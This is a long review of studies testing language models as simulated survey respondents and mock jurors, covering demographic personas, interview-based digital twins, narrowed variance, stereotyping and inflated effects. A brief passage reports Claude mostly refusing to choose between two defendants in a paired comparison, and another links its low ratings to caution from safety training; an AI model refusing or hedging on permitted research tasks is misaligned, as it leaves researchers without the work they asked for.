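| A paragraph the person had written about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |

Always picking the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so the demographic persona added about one percentage point. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

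The best-known result of the original run was that interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. On that scale, the interview simulation in the rerun scores 87%, the demographic persona 76%, and always picking the most common answer 75%. Without the last two scores for comparison, a figure like 85% makes a simulation seem much better at capturing what is particular to each person than it is.

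Demographic personas score low mostly because demographics are weak predictors of survey answers, so a better model would not raise the score much. Park and colleagues also trained an ordinary statistical classifier on about 840 other participants' answers to each question. Given the same five facts about a person, it reached only 62.1%. Demographics are similarly weak predictors of how mock jurors vote.

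Interviews help because they contain facts relevant to the survey questions. They stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The model still scored 67.1% when the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random. It scored 68.7% with bullet-point summaries, so people's manner of speaking contributes little. A juror's interview would presumably help to the extent that it covered matters close to the case.

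Richer descriptions didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions of people's choices were off by 0.27 with demographics alone and by 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Guessing the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. What people say about themselves may not predict well what they do when money is at stake. A verdict might resemble either an opinion or a choice in one of these games, so it is hard to say how much an interview would improve a synthetic juror.

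Four of the researchers have since co-founded companies that simulate people with AI, one of which builds on this study. They therefore have some interest in interviews looking better than demographics, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding the companies. The result is more credible because a separate team found the same weakness in demographic personas.

### Digital twins

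Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) were less impressed by rich descriptions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins, which are models prompted with a real person's data, by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They then put new questions to both the twins and the people in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring algorithms.

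On average, the twins' answers and those of personas with only 14 demographic facts were both off by 25% of the length of the answer scale, compared with 27% for a model given no information about the person and 37% for random answers. The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. Across people, their answers correlated weakly with the real ones, at 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic personas and 0.08 for the model given no information.

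Peng and colleagues use an example to show how the twins' correlation could improve while their accuracy did not. Two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Demographic personas might answer 3 and 3, while twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins' answers are in the right order.

The twins' average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers calculated that this is about the error expected from asking ten people at random, so a trial consultant who only wants an average might do as well by surveying ten randomly chosen people.

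The two studies agree on demographic personas but disagree on whether a long description fixes them. The questions they used probably explain part of this disagreement. Park and colleagues used interviews about people's lives and views to predict their answers about politics, religion, family and work, whereas many of Peng and colleagues' questions had little to do with the information their twins were given.

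The studies also calculate correlations differently. Park and colleagues mostly correlate answers within a person, which tests whether the model can predict, say, that someone is more sociable than anxious. Peng and colleagues correlate across people, which tests whether it can predict who is more sociable than whom, the kind of comparison a lawyer needs when choosing between two prospective jurors. For the interview simulations, the correlation on the personality test was 0.83 within people but only 0.56 across them.

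### Too alike within groups, too far apart between them

Simulated samples usually vary less than human ones. Peng and colleagues' twins had a smaller spread than people on 154 of 164 outcomes, and Hullman and colleagues list six other comparisons with similar results, including one by Bisbee and colleagues (2024). But the total spread mixes two things that can go wrong in opposite directions. If Y is an answer and G is the group a person belongs to, then

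Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G]).

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation, and E for an average. The first term is the average variance within groups, which measures how much people in the same group disagree. The second is the variance of the groups' averages.

Suppose that four mock jurors from each of two equal-sized groups rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100, and that a model then simulates all eight. The numbers are invented:

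| | Group A's ratings | Group B's ratings | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock jurors | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 500 | 25 |
| Synthetic jurors | 66, 68, 72, 74 | 36, 38, 42, 44 | 10 | 225 |

Both sets of ratings average 55, so comparing only the overall averages would reveal no problem. The mock jurors average 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and group membership accounts for 5% of the total variance in their ratings. The synthetic jurors average 70 in group A and 40 in group B, and group membership accounts for 96%. If everyone who gives a rating of 65 or more votes to convict, half of the mock jurors in group A and a quarter of those in group B would convict, compared with all of the synthetic jurors in group A and none in group B. A lawyer who trusted the simulation would think the case depended on keeping group A off the jury.

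Park and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this calculation for real survey answers, with political ideology in place of the groups. In the demographic simulation, the standard deviation was 0.70 times the human one. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 among people. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that goes with ideology, so if the human variance is set at 100, the split looks like this:

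| | People | Demographic personas | Personas with interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that goes with ideology | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Remaining variance | 93 | 33 | 65 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 76 |

These numbers are approximate because they come from averages over many questions, but they show the same pattern as the invented example. With demographic personas, the model's answers have more than twice as much variance that follows ideology as people's answers do, and only about a third as much of the remaining variance. With richer personas, both amounts are closer to those for people, but the first is still too high and the second too low.

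Answers to different questions can also be too strongly correlated in a simulated sample. The average correlation between two survey questions was 0.12 among people and 0.36 in the demographic simulation. Real people often hold combinations of views that their politics would not predict, and simulated people do so less often. A simulated jury might therefore include too few conservatives who distrust the police or liberals who want long sentences.

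### Where the distortions come from

Part of the narrowing would occur even if the model's estimates for each group were perfect. Giving every member the group's average answer minimizes the expected squared error of guesses based on the group alone, but it leaves no variance within the group. A builder who asks for each persona's most likely answer, and judges the result by how often it is right, also encourages this flattening. Drawing answers at random from each group's correct distribution would restore the disagreement, but more individual guesses would be wrong.

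This can't explain why the groups' simulated answers are too far apart, because a model that gave each group's average answer would get the gaps between groups right. The usual explanation is stereotyping. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who asked models to answer open questions as members of various groups, including questions about what it is like to have a certain identity. The models' answers tended to be closer to what outsiders expected group members to say than to what the members said themselves.

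A plausible reason is that, in the training text, people seldom state their race or sex before giving an opinion, but writers who discuss a group have to name it. A label such as "a 60-year-old Black woman" may then lead a model to draw more on writing about such women than on writing by them. Models also seem to have trouble with people who don't fit the stereotype. Another study cited by Hullman and colleagues found models less consistent when the persona's view clashed with its profile, as with a conservative who is open to immigration.

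A side experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that the two distortions have different causes. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' real answers and gave it only the five demographic facts about each new person. The spread stayed narrow, at 0.71 times the human spread, but the average correlation with ideology fell to 0.43. By the same arithmetic as above, the variance associated with ideology is about 9, close to the human figure of 7 and well below the 16 for Opus 5.5. Training on real answers seems to have corrected much of the exaggerated party gap. It couldn't restore the disagreement within groups, because the model still had no other information about the individuals. The comparison is loose, since it involves two different models.

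Researchers also suspect the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. If raters consistently favour one kind of answer, the model will come to give it nearly every time. Opus 5.5 has strong defaults. When Park and colleagues ran it 200 times without telling it anything about the person, it gave the same answer every time on 83% of the questions. With a thin demographic persona, it still gave the default answer 75% of the time, and it matched the real person's answer only 61% of the time.

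But neither Park and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues compared a model before and after preference training, so they can't show that it causes the narrowing. GPT-4o also went through such training, yet it showed little narrowing with demographic personas in Park and colleagues' earlier run. Preference training may therefore contribute, but it isn't enough to cause the narrowing alone. Because the two models differed, a builder also can't assume that a newer model's answers will have a more realistic spread than its predecessor's, or even the same spread.

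Longer personas written by a model probably would not help. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab discusses simulated focus groups for political campaigns in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026). He says that models imitate average behaviour well but are poor at imitating outliers, who can matter a great deal in politics because they influence others. Karpas considers asking a chatbot to invent a persona one of the flimsier methods. Even the self-written paragraphs in Park and colleagues' study, which contained true facts about real people, did no better than five demographic labels.

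### Which findings hold for newer models

Demographic personas have remained weak with every model tested so far. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and performance remained modest at best. The weakness was still there in the rerun with Opus 5.5. With interviews and survey answers, though, the simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the model's default only 64% of the time, whereas with demographic personas they agreed with the default more often than with the person.

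Exaggerated treatment effects have also persisted. Park and colleagues measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, so too little spread in the answers inflates d even when the difference is right. Across the five experiments, demographic simulation overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and simulation from interviews and survey answers by 4.9. In one experiment, people showed practically no effect (d = 0.04), but the demographic simulation produced a statistically significant one of 0.23. Five experiments are too few for a general estimate, and the factor of two that Bickley reports for GPT-4 is based on many more experiments.

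Models also remain more rational than people. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to display perfect knowledge where people made mistakes, and they failed to show some well-known biases on new materials. For example, they showed no bias towards a preselected option in a new experiment, but a strong one in a famous experiment that was probably in their training data. In Park and colleagues' economic games, richer descriptions did not reduce excessive rationality. This could be a serious problem for jury simulations, since much jury research is about lapses such as misunderstanding an instruction or failing to ignore inadmissible evidence.

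The evidence on political bias has become more reassuring. The twins were more willing than the people they simulated to pay taxes for healthcare, more favourable to regulating fees, and more accepting of algorithmic hiring. However, Park and colleagues found that demographic simulation with Opus 5.5 leaned liberal by only 0.03 standard deviations on 92 survey questions related to ideology. The studies asked different questions, so the smaller lean may not mean that the models have improved. Although Park and colleagues' simulated sample had almost no overall lean, it still placed its liberals and conservatives too far apart.

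Accuracy still differs between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In the rerun with demographic personas, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. Some of that gap may come from the people themselves, whose consistency over two weeks differed by 3.5 points between education groups. Adding interviews and survey answers cut the accuracy gap to 2.7 points. The interview alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points compared with demographics.

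Training on human answers can improve simulations further. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and got more accurate predictions. Park and colleagues trained the small Qwen model on other participants' answers. It reached 75.2% on the survey when they gave it the interviews and surveys, but only 62.2% when they gave it just demographics, about the same as the frontier model scored with demographics alone.

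### The case for exploratory use

Researchers who defend simulation mostly recommend it for early, exploratory work. Anthis and colleagues (2025) called it a promising research method in the title of a position paper. In Stanford HAI's article *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Anthis argues that social science needs tools that can keep pace with a fast-changing society, and that another year of work could improve simulation substantially. Results from late 2026 partly support this prediction. Combining interviews and survey answers closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulation and people across eight measures of distortion, but it required two hours of each person's time.

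Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulations. Some researchers check a simulation against people in one setting and then trust it in another. Others simulate first, to find confusing questions or choose between designs, and then run the study on people. The second approach is much easier to defend, because researchers check predictions against human data before relying on them. It also uses the models' main strength, ranking treatments. According to Bickley, combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

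Novelli similarly thinks political parties shouldn't use simulated focus groups to find out how voters make sense of politics, because so much of that depends on things like silence and embarrassment. Novelli considers them fine for internal brainstorming but too risky for deciding whether to enter an alliance.

Some exploratory uses are still risky, such as using simulations as pilot studies. Researchers often use a pilot to decide how many participants the main study needs, and exaggerated effects make that number far too small. The interview simulations in Park and colleagues' study implied samples of 3 to 20 people per condition, while the real effects required 21 to 145, excluding the experiment with almost no human effect. A researcher who relied on the simulation would probably run a study too small to detect a real effect and might conclude that there was none.

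Screening ideas by simulation can also lead researchers to miss real effects without noticing. A human study will catch an effect the model wrongly predicted, but nobody runs the study if the model predicts no effect. This is most worrying where models do worst, on race and gender and on people who don't think like the rest of their group. One safeguard is to test a few of the rejected ideas on people anyway.

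A small sample of human answers can also predict other people's answers about as well as simulation does. Park and colleagues trained their classifier on different numbers of participants to predict answers to a new question from demographics and other survey answers. With 50 people it reached 60.9%, about the same as demographic simulation with Opus 5.5, and with 200 it reached 69.8%, about the same as simulation from two-hour interviews. The classifier needs a survey from everyone whose answer it predicts, but a researcher who already has such data may learn more from asking 200 people the new question than from simulating thousands of demographic personas.

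## Tests against human mock jurors in criminal cases

Few studies have given models and people the same criminal case. Two report detailed results, both for models from 2024 and 2025. In one, the models rated guilt slightly higher than people did but convicted less than half as often. In the other, Claude failed to draw an inference that people generally drew, and this accounted for most of its average error. A 2026 benchmark covers newer models but compares them with only twelve people.

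### Higher ratings but fewer convictions

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, on the 24 versions of Fraser and colleagues' sexual-assault case. Each model received each version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses. The prompts told the models to act as jurors but gave no age, sex, race or other personal details, so the experiment tested how the models judge by default, not how they judge when given a persona.

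The models seem to have needed a higher rating than people did before they would convict. About half of Fraser's participants (49%) convicted, so their cut-off was probably close to their mean rating of 59. The models' mean rating was about 64, but they convicted in only 21% of responses. If their ratings roughly followed a bell curve, their cut-off was about 70.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the models came closer than the mock jurors to the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some responses explained that a not-guilty verdict doesn't mean the defendant is innocent. The models were still inaccurate as synthetic jurors, because the mock jurors were less strict.

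Ignoring the models' verdicts and counting every rating above 60 as a vote to convict would overcorrect for this. The models' ratings cluster in the sixties, so roughly two-thirds of them would count as guilty votes. For Claude, whose ratings averaged 62 and hardly varied, the share would be about 80%.

Claude's own verdicts were at the other extreme. Sun and colleagues report no significant difference between the models' verdicts, but in their regression tables Claude's odds of convicting are only 1–2% of o1's. This implies that Claude convicted in about 1% of its responses or fewer and the two OpenAI models in roughly 30%, so the 21% average is not close to any of the three models' rates.

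Before giving a verdict, the models also answered nine questions, for example about the accuser's credibility and whether they worried about appearing racist. Any caution these questions caused probably explains little of the gap, because in a pilot without them, GPT-4o and Claude convicted in 26% of responses, with nearly the same mean rating.

The standard deviation of the ratings was 2.7 for Claude, 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.8 for o1, compared with 22 to 32 for people. The real difference is probably larger, because the models' figures pool all 24 versions of the case and so include the effects of changing it, while the human figures only measure disagreement among people who read the same version.

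But this is not a fair test of whether synthetic jurors can disagree as people do, because the models were given no personas, so the 32 responses to each version are repeated draws from a single juror. Claude's lower temperature, 0.5 compared with 1 for the OpenAI models, would have narrowed its ratings further.

### Which features of the case changed the verdicts

The models matched people on two of the four features that the experiment varied:

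| Change in the case | Effect on people | Effect on models | Odds ratio for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five accusers instead of one | More convictions | More convictions | 18.2 |
| White defendant instead of Black | More convictions | More convictions | 1.6 |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | No robust effect | Slightly more convictions | 1.25 |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | No robust effect | More convictions | 1.6 |

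The odds of conviction are the number of guilty verdicts for every not-guilty one, and the odds ratio is how many times higher those odds become when a feature of the case changes. The resulting change in the conviction rate can be modest. The ratio of 1.6 for race corresponds to roughly 24% guilty verdicts for White defendants and 18% for Black ones. The number of accusers had a much larger effect, with a conviction rate of about 3% with one accuser and 39% with five. Half of the versions had only one accuser, and the models nearly always acquitted in those, so the other features had little room to change the verdict.

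The match on race is more impressive than the match on number of accusers, because the direction of the race effect was less obvious. Most people would guess that more accusers lead to more convictions, but many earlier studies found harsher judgments of minority defendants. The verdicts are better evidence of the race effect than the ratings, because the accepted manuscript gives the same test statistics for the effects of race and delay on the ratings, presumably by mistake.

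The match on race and accusers probably doesn't come from recall alone, though it rests on a single case. The models' training data may have included Fraser and colleagues' article, which was published in 2023, but a model that simply recalled the findings would be unlikely to convict so rarely or respond to the reporting delay.

The two mismatches are small. The models' ratings fell by only about three points out of 100 between the shortest and longest delays. The effect of the defendant's job was even smaller, and was statistically significant partly because there were so many responses. Comparing the sizes of the effects is therefore more informative than counting the significant ones.

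The number of accusers and the delay both affected o1's ratings more than the other models' ratings. Sun and colleagues had expected o1 to show less bias because of its stronger reasoning.

The researchers also showed the models two transcripts at once, identical except for one feature, and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. Claude mostly refused to choose. GPT-4o and o1 always picked the defendant with five accusers and, in another comparison, the one whose accuser had reported sooner, consistent with their answers in separate sessions. But o1 also always picked the landscaper over the dentist, although the models had judged the dentist slightly more harshly in separate sessions. A direct comparison can reverse an effect, so this is another reason to use separate sessions.

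Sun and colleagues used the nine extra questions to examine why a feature changed the ratings. Their mediation analysis tested whether the feature changed an intermediate judgment that was in turn associated with the final rating. With five accusers, for instance, the models rated the defendant as more likely to commit sexual assault in a wide variety of situations, and responses with that judgment also had higher guilt ratings. For White defendants, the models rated the accused as a more typical sex offender and reported more personal shame about his behaviour. In the main analysis, worry about appearing racist did not explain the effect of race.

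These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. The models answered all the questions before rating guilt, so they may have chosen a rating that fitted their earlier answers. Each judgment was also measured with only one question, and it is unclear what a model's rating of its own shame measures.

One result suggests that the models' guilt ratings did not always match their stated beliefs. The more strongly a response endorsed the belief that trauma makes memories stronger, the more a delay lowered its guilt rating, although that belief implies that a long delay should matter less.

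### A confession that leaves out the defendant's name

Harrington and Stillwell ran a closer test of persona conditioning by modeling each synthetic juror on a particular participant. They recruited about 1,200 American adults eligible for federal juries through Prolific, an online research platform. They then gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 five demographic traits for each participant and the same case.

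Two men, George and William, stand trial together for armed robbery. George has confessed to the police, and the juror must rate from 0 to 10 how much his statement raises the likelihood of finding William guilty. Each participant read one of four versions. In three of them, George says that he committed the robbery with William, with "the other person", or with a blank in place of the name. In the fourth, he says that on the drive to the robbery, he and a third man, John, planned to kill the victims, and William later testifies that he was in the car but couldn't hear them.

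The wordings come from a line of US Supreme Court cases. The Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, but William's lawyer can't question George if George doesn't testify. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Court held that admitting a confession that names the other defendant violates this right, even if the judge tells jurors to disregard it when deciding that defendant's case. The Court later did not allow the name to be replaced with a blank in *Gray v. Maryland* (1998), but it allowed "the other person" in *Samia v. United States* (2023). Whether such an edit protects the other defendant therefore depends largely on whether jurors work out who "the other person" is.

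Over the four wordings together, the models' errors were as follows:

| Source of the prediction | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| The human average, used for everyone | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

The 2.03 figure is the mean absolute error from guessing the human average for every juror, which is usually smaller than the difference between two jurors' ratings. Harrington and Stillwell treat it as the natural disagreement among jurors and conclude that even GPT-4.1 is less consistent than people. If human ratings follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen people would differ by about 2.9 points on average. By that comparison, GPT-4.1 did somewhat better than a randomly chosen person and Gemini about the same. All three models did worse than guessing the human average regardless of who the juror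 is.

Claude's large error came mostly from two of the wordings. Harrington and Stillwell publish average ratings by education level for pairs of wordings, and combining those groups gives these approximate means:

| How the confession refers to William | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| "The other person" or a blank | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| By name, or only through his place in the car | 5.9 | 5.4 |

Claude was too low by more than four points with the name hidden, and by about half a point with the other two wordings.

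People apparently inferred that the unnamed accomplice was William, the only other person on trial for the robbery. Explanations from GPT-4.1 and Gemini often included this inference, while Claude's tended to reject it. One of Claude's explanations was that the statement provided "no evidence linking William to the robbery" because it didn't name him.

A juror should not treat the fact that someone is on trial as evidence of guilt, and the inference from "the other person" to William depends on his being on trial, so Claude may have answered as a careful lawyer would. But the study was about how jurors would react, and on that question Claude was badly wrong. A court that relied on Claude would conclude that either edit protects William, while the human ratings suggest that neither does. The human evidence is also limited, because participants were told to believe George and were not given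 the usual instruction to use his confession only against George.

Harrington and Stillwell suspect that safety training and hidden instructions made Claude cautious. They cite a published copy of the instructions Anthropic gives Claude in its chat product, which include avoiding harmful responses. But these instructions don't mention jurors' inferences, and general caution would have lowered all the ratings, not mainly those for the hidden-name wordings. A more specific tendency, such as requiring explicit identification before counting a statement against someone, fits the results better. The study can't show where such a tendency came from.

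Claude's good match on the other two wordings may also be partly luck. Its ratings for that pair had a standard deviation of more than two points, compared with less than one when the name was hidden. It may have rated the named confession well above people's average and the one about the car well below it, in which case the two errors would cancel.

GPT-4.1's average signed error was close to zero, almost certainly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In the named version, it gave a rating of 9 to every juror in several large groups. People can't have averaged near 9 for that version, because their ratings for the named and car wordings together averaged 5.9, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. GPT-4.1 must therefore have rated the named confession too high and at least one of the others too low. Harrington and Stillwell describe it as having no consistent directional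 bias, which is true of the average but probably not of the individual wordings.

Courts most need to know the effect of changing the wording, so reporting the error for each wording would be more useful than one overall score. The response scale is another weakness. Its top point, "100% more likely", literally means twice as likely, but many participants may have read it as certainty. People and models could have interpreted it differently.

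### Did identity dictate the ratings?

Harrington and Stillwell argue that the models treated demographic traits as rules that fixed a juror's rating. They point to GPT-4.1, which rated the named confession 9 for all 46 Black jurors, all 33 with only a high-school diploma, all 22 with an associate degree, all 64 earning $50,000 to $74,999 and all 39 in the next income bracket.

But the same pattern would appear if GPT-4.1 had given nearly everyone a 9. If it gave a 9 to 99% of the roughly 300 jurors in this version, regardless of identity, the chance that all 22 jurors with an associate degree received a 9 would be about 80%. The chance would be 63% for all 46 Black jurors and 53% for all 64 jurors in the larger income group. These groups also all received the same rating, but their ratings should differ if identity determined them.

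The ratings for jurors outside these groups would settle the matter. If most of those were also 9, identity had little to do with the ratings. A further test would change one trait in a profile, keep the rest the same, and see whether the rating changes. Harrington and Stillwell have published their data, so others can at least do the first check.

Six of Claude's explanations contained phrases such as "as someone with higher education", and all six came with a rating of 2. This at first suggested that Claude made educated jurors more sceptical. But when the name was hidden, Claude gave nearly everyone a rating of about 2, whatever their education. The researchers rightly concluded that Claude was using education to justify a rating it would have given anyway.

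One of Harrington and Stillwell's smaller findings is harder to attribute to uniformity. With the "other person" wording, Claude gave a 3 to all seven American Indian or Alaska Native jurors. They interpret this as scepticism tied to ethnicity. But Claude's ratings for the two hidden-name wordings averaged 1.9 and varied little, so a 3 was probably relatively high. Identity may have had an effect in the opposite direction, but seven jurors are too few to be sure.

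Removing demographic details from the personas might improve a simulation if the model stereotypes, but it would change almost nothing if the model gives the same answer for every persona. In that case, the problem is that the model doesn't reproduce the disagreement among real jurors.

Signed errors offer another way to check for stereotyping. If a model's signed error is the same for two groups, the gap between its ratings for them is the same as the human gap. The tables give these errors by party:

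| Model | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.18 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −2.20 | −2.43 | −2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +1.12 | +0.67 | +0.63 |

Among human mock jurors, Republicans rated the confession 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than Democrats. The gap was about 0.2 points smaller with GPT-4.1 and Claude. With Gemini it shifted by 0.5 points, so Democratic personas rated the confession slightly higher than Republican ones. One passage of the article reports a party gap of 1.59 points for Gemini, but that figure is incompatible with the table, and a later passage reports the small reversed gap.

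The figures for ethnicity are similar. Gemini's signed error was +0.73 for White jurors and +0.82 for Black jurors, so it barely changed the difference between them. Claude's error was −2.36 for White jurors, −2.44 for Black jurors and −1.96 for Hispanic jurors, although Harrington and Stillwell also describe it as underrating the evidence most for marginalised jurors. The largest difference for GPT-4.1 was 0.8 points, between Hispanic and Asian jurors. Chance could easily produce it, since each of those groups had little more than a hundred people and there were many possible comparisons.

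These tables therefore show little of the exaggeration between groups that Park and colleagues found in survey answers. One reason may be that a robbery confession has no obvious political side. Averaging over the four wordings could also hide gaps that point in opposite directions. The study had no run without personas, so it can't show whether the five traits improved the predictions. Harrington and Stillwell had more success after training an open model on their participants' answers.

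### Newer models and the defendant's own words

Wu turned the 500 invented criminal cases into a benchmark called JuryBench and ran it on twenty newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twelve simulated jurors decide each case with and without a statement from the defendant. Each case also has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it, such as a poor Black woman and a rich, educated one. The alleged facts and evidence stay the same. The runs produced more than 400,000 decisions.

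Wu had an expert score the severity of every possible charge, up to 15, with not guilty as 0. The effect of a statement is the severity of the verdict without it minus the severity with it, so a positive number means speaking helped the defendant.

Fifteen of the twenty models gave slightly more severe verdicts on average after the defendant's statement. The effect ranged from +0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3, both small on a 15-point scale. Between 68% and 86% of decisions did not change in severity. Some simulated jurors accepted a defendant's explanation and acquitted, while others treated remorse as an admission of guilt or an emotional speech as a performance.

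Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in the averages. With GPT-5.4, for example, the verdict was milder with the statement in 8.3% of decisions and harsher in 8.8%. Some of these changes may be chance variation between runs. Repeating the version without a statement would have measured that variation.

Wu compared the models with people on 25 of the cases. Twelve Americans without legal training chose a charge, read the defendant's statement and chose again. Their verdicts stayed the same 70% of the time, became harsher 17% of the time and milder 13%. The statement's average effect was −0.29, in the same direction as for 16 of the 20 models.

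This is encouraging but weak evidence. Of about 300 pairs of human decisions, roughly 50 became harsher and 40 milder, a difference that chance could explain. On the same cases, the models' average effects ranged from +0.50 to −0.92. The human effect was near the middle of that range, so some models were bound to be close to it. A lawyer deciding whether a client should speak could get opposite advice from two models, and twelve people are too few to show which model to trust.

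In nearly every model, conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than moderates, and moderates gave harsher verdicts than liberals. Wu compares this with studies in which conservative mock jurors were more likely to convict. The direction of the effect may well be right, but JuryBench can't show whether its size is, because nearly all of the twelve participants described themselves as close to the political centre.

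The prompts also encouraged this result. The instructions for writing the juror profiles told GPT-5.4 to include each juror's likely perspective on a jury. One profile describes a liberal woman who attended Black Lives Matter protests and is "likely to emphasize defendant rights". The verdict prompt adds that the juror's background may affect the decision. A model that gives this juror a lenient verdict is partly following its instructions. Harrington and Stillwell's prompts gave only a party label and four other traits, and party made little difference to their models' ratings. The cases and models also differed, but the wording of the profiles probably contributed to the difference in results.

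JuryBench's measure of shared background has a similar problem, because it measures political sympathy rather than whether the juror and defendant share an age, race or occupation. GPT-5.4 scored each defendant from −5 (likely to win sympathy from conservatives) to +5 (likely to win it from liberals). Wu multiplied this score by the juror's ideology score, which has the same range, to calculate their fit. A defendant at +3 has a fit of 12 with a juror at +4 and −12 with a juror at −4.

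For a large majority of models, a better fit went with a more favourable response to the defendant's statement. Fit predicted this response more consistently than the statement's emotional force or remorse did. Even before hearing the statement, jurors tended to be more lenient towards the stereotypical defendant when the politics matched and harsher when they didn't.

This is good evidence that the defendant's background affects the models' verdicts, because the alleged facts and evidence were the same for both defendants. It is much weaker evidence that real jurors would react in the same way or to the same extent. GPT-5.4 invented the defendants and the jurors and estimated who would sympathise with whom. An expert trained in sociology corrected 51 of the sympathy scores, but that check doesn't measure how real jurors respond. Wu dropped background fit from the analysis of the human answers,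 so the benchmark's most prominent finding has not yet been tested on people.

### Commercial synthetic juries

Products sold to lawyers have received less public testing. The law firm Holland & Hart quotes the conclusion of a 2025 analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno, who compared commercial AI mock jurors with people in two cases. They found that the products' predictions "differ widely from human decisions" and varied between products and even within the same one. The quoted conclusion includes no error figures, so it doesn't show whether the disagreement was larger than in the academic studies.

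The Holland & Hart post argues that models can only guess about a new case because nobody has written about how jurors will react to it. This objection is not sufficient, since GPT-4 predicted the results of unpublished survey experiments fairly well. The post also predicts that an experienced jury consultant will be more reliable. This may be true, but the post doesn't test consultants' predictions against those of models.

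A vendor reports a more favourable result. *A Human vs. Machine Mock Trial*, by Reeves and Yeykelis, describes a 2026 comparison between one live mock jury and 100 AI jurors in a fictitious civil case. The software combined the AI jurors into 10,000 different juries. The most common outcome, which occurred in 23% of them, was also the closest to the human result. Reeves and Yeykelis conclude that people and AI generally agreed, and that the AI cost about a tenth as much.

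One human jury can't establish that. Even if the simulation were perfect, a second group of people might reach a different result, since the most common outcome came from only 23% of the simulated juries. The 10,000 combinations don't make the test stronger, because they reuse the same 100 AI jurors and any bias those jurors share. A convincing test would need many human juries, or at least many individual mock jurors, across several cases that the vendor had not chosen.

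## Simulated judgments of reasonableness, consent and contract terms

Many legal questions depend on what an ordinary or reasonable person would think or do. A driver who injures somebody usually has to pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. The police may not carry out unreasonable searches, and a company may not advertise in a way that would mislead a reasonable consumer. Language models could help by estimating what ordinary people consider reasonable, which is a narrower task than predicting a trial's verdict. In tests, answers from 2024 and 2025 models often followed the same pattern as people's but differed in magnitude, sometimes by a lot.

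### Why judges rely on intuition

Reasonableness is vague by design. Unlike a rule such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, which anyone can apply by reading a speedometer, the standard of reasonable care requires somebody to judge what the circumstances call for, such as how quickly a supermarket must clean up a spill. Jaeger (2021) points out in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* that jurors typically hear only a brief instruction about "ordinary care" or a reasonably prudent person, and that the judge may not be free to explain it further.

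Judges answer the question themselves when they think reasonable people could not disagree. Arbel's main example is *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999). A television advertisement listed a T-shirt for 75 Pepsi points, a leather jacket for 1,450 and a fighter jet for 7,000,000. John Leonard gathered enough points for the jet and sued when Pepsico refused to supply it. Judge Kimba Wood ruled for Pepsico because "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the advertisement as an offer. She may well have been right, but Arbel objects that nobody had tested this assumption on the teenagers Pepsico was targeting.

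Critics have long complained that judges seem to model the reasonable person on themselves. Surveys would provide better evidence, but even government agencies often do without new ones. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "made in the USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a consumer survey that was about 25 years old.

### Negligence: what others do and what a precaution costs

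"The Generative Reasonable Person" (Arbel, 2025, revised 2026) repeats three published studies with language models in place of the human participants. In two of these replications, Arbel compares independent sessions that received different versions of a case. A model passes if its answers shift in the same direction as people's when the facts change. This design doesn't require assuming that a model's 6 out of 10 means the same as a person's. It also makes it harder, though not impossible, for a model to pass by repeating a study's results from its training data.

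Arbel tested eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but used only seven in the negligence study. All three studies ran both with and without demographic personas.

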